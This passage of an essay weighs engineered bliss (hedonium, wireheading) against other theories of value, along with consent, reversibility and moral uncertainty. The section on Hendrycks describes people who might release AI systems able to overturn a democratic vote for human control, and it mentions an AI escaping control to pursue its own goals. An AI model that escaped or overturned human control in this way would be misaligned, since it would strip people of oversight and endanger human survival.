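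Hedonium is the same scenario with even more taken away. Yudkowsky's argument won't persuade a hedonist, who can reply that boredom is just another unpleasant feeling and that a future is better without it. For everyone else, it is a strong warning against giving a powerful optimiser one simple goal. The argument also applies to Pearce's plan if the engineers change more than they intend, for example by making people so content that they stop being curious.

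In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may behave like a product of several factors rather than a sum. For example, if a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of five factors, four perfect scores and one of 0.1 multiply to 0.1, so a single serious failing loses 90 percent of the value. Scores of 0.8 on all five multiply to only 0.33. If pleasure and freedom are both factors, a blissful population without freedom could be nearly as bad as no population.

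### A cosmos of bliss

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the people building AI might act on the hedonist view in the table. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians hold influential posts at the leading AI companies and that their theory favours filling the universe with blissful AIs. They might risk human extinction without wanting it. Hendrycks imagines a democratic vote to keep people in control of society. A utilitarian who thought that this would deprive AIs of an astronomical amount of happiness might release systems able to overturn the result, even if doing so carried some risk of extinction.

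Hendrycks's evidence that there are many such people is thin. He quotes a single estimate, from the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Much of the rest concerns who has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a great deal of effort into preventing human extinction. Hendrycks says it is possible that none of the people he names endorse extinction.

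Utilitarians also have their own reasons to keep humans in charge. They may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear that AIs would suffer. An AI system that escaped control would pursue whatever goals it had, and there is little reason to expect those to include anyone's bliss. The danger Hendrycks describes therefore arises only if someone is confident both that utilitarianism is true and that a particular AI system would act on it.

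He proposes that AI systems follow common-sense morality instead, and offers a theory called Eigenism, which says that how much people care about others should depend on how closely they are connected to them. This explains why parents may favour their own children, and it gives humans a reason not to step aside for happier strangers. But people also feel more connected to those of their own nation or sex, and favouring them is often unjust. An unpopular conclusion also isn't enough to refute impartial concern, since slave owners didn't welcome concern for slaves.

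Hendrycks's best argument holds even if utilitarianism is true. If a universe full of bliss were the best possible outcome, a few employees would still have no right to gamble everyone else's lives on it.

### Consent and the way back

The table ranks outcomes regardless of how people reached them. Two contented populations could be identical even if each adult in the first chose the condition and machines forced it on the second. A strict hedonist can object only to the fear and resistance along the way, which a clever enough machine might avoid. On most other moral views, forcing it on people is a serious wrong in itself.

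Pearce reverses this argument, asking in his original essay whether it is permissible to compel others to suffer once any form of distress has become optional. A ban on raising one's own mood is also an imposition, and nobody consented to the mood they were born with. This is a powerful argument for letting adults choose, but a weaker one for heritable changes, because parents would choose them for children who can't yet agree, though parents who decline a change have also chosen for their children.

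Consent to a pleasure technology is unusually hard to judge. A craving can override a person's settled wishes, as it did for Portenoy's patient with her dial. Approval afterwards is weak evidence, because a device that makes everything feel good will also make having used it feel good. A better test would periodically return users to their old mood for long enough to think, then let them decide whether to continue. Nozick's tank includes such a pause. Even this test isn't neutral, because someone who has just lost a great pleasure may choose it again only to escape the contrast.

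People who can stop at will may also lose the desire to. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) makes a sympathetic case for engineered bliss but expects that society would probably lose a whole generation of people to perfecting a single kind of euphoria. He imagines someone who can switch on an energetic high and come down at will without discomfort. During the high, they are far more motivated and seek out others who live the same way. They may eventually settle among them permanently, still able to leave but no longer wanting to because their values have shifted.

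A society's ability to reverse a mistaken turn to engineered pleasure depends on some people remaining outside it. Alexander asks whether Bostrom's utopians would have their own Amish, and takes up Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the machines don't come to the rescue. A climber who falls there might call for help, so Alexander wonders whether such zones would need a safe word. A zone of bliss raises a similar question about whether people could leave. If they can, and if some people never enter, a mistake can still be corrected. A worldwide arrangement with no exceptions could be a catastrophe even if most of its members were glad of it, because nobody could find out that they were wrong.

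### Acting without knowing which theory is right

The decision may have to be made before anyone settles which theory of value is true. One common proposal is to weight an outcome's score under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, as is done with uncertain facts. Suppose hedonism and the theory with several goods are equally likely. Hedonium scores 100 under hedonism and 0 under the other theory, while active lives at a higher mood score 70 and 95. The expected score is then 50 for hedonium and 82.5 for active lives.

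But nobody knows how to put the two theories on one scale. A hedonist may object that hedonium would contain a million times as much pleasure as active lives. If hedonium keeps its 100, active lives then score 0.0001 on hedonism and about 47.5 overall, so hedonium scores higher. If a theory assigns astronomical value to one outcome, it can determine the decision even for people who think the theory is probably false.

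In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offered a compromise in which hedonium would take every galaxy in the reachable universe except the Milky Way. Since there are something like a hundred billion of these galaxies, a hedonist would lose about one part in a hundred billion, and people would still have a galaxy in which to build civilisations for billions of years. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill examine bargains of this kind, in which groups with different values each get most of what they care about. Such bargains work best when the parties care about different things. They could fail if one group held nearly all the power, or if some groups extracted concessions by threatening to create what others most hate. Someone who thinks hedonium is evil, not just wasteful, would have no reason to accept Bostrom's division.

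A more cautious approach is to put off whatever can't be undone. Bostrom (2013) argues that if people are unsure whether an outcome would be bad but sure that it wouldn't be good, they have reason to avoid it. He also imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes, and even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose one that only looked best at the time. He therefore wants humanity to keep its options open and improve its judgement first, without corrupting its values. Mass wireheading is particularly risky by that standard because it could damage the motives and judgement people would need to correct it. This applies to hedonists too, because they might later discover a better way of making minds happy and have nobody left who cared to try it.

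Bostrom describes a delay of several million years as "brief" compared with how long a well-arranged future could last, but the roughly 280 million people whom Pearce's revision counts as living with major depression can't wait that long for relief. Treating them doesn't require humanity to choose its final condition, since most treatments help one consenting person at a time and can usually be stopped. The argument for delay applies to universal, permanent changes, so it isn't a reason to withhold a better antidepressant.
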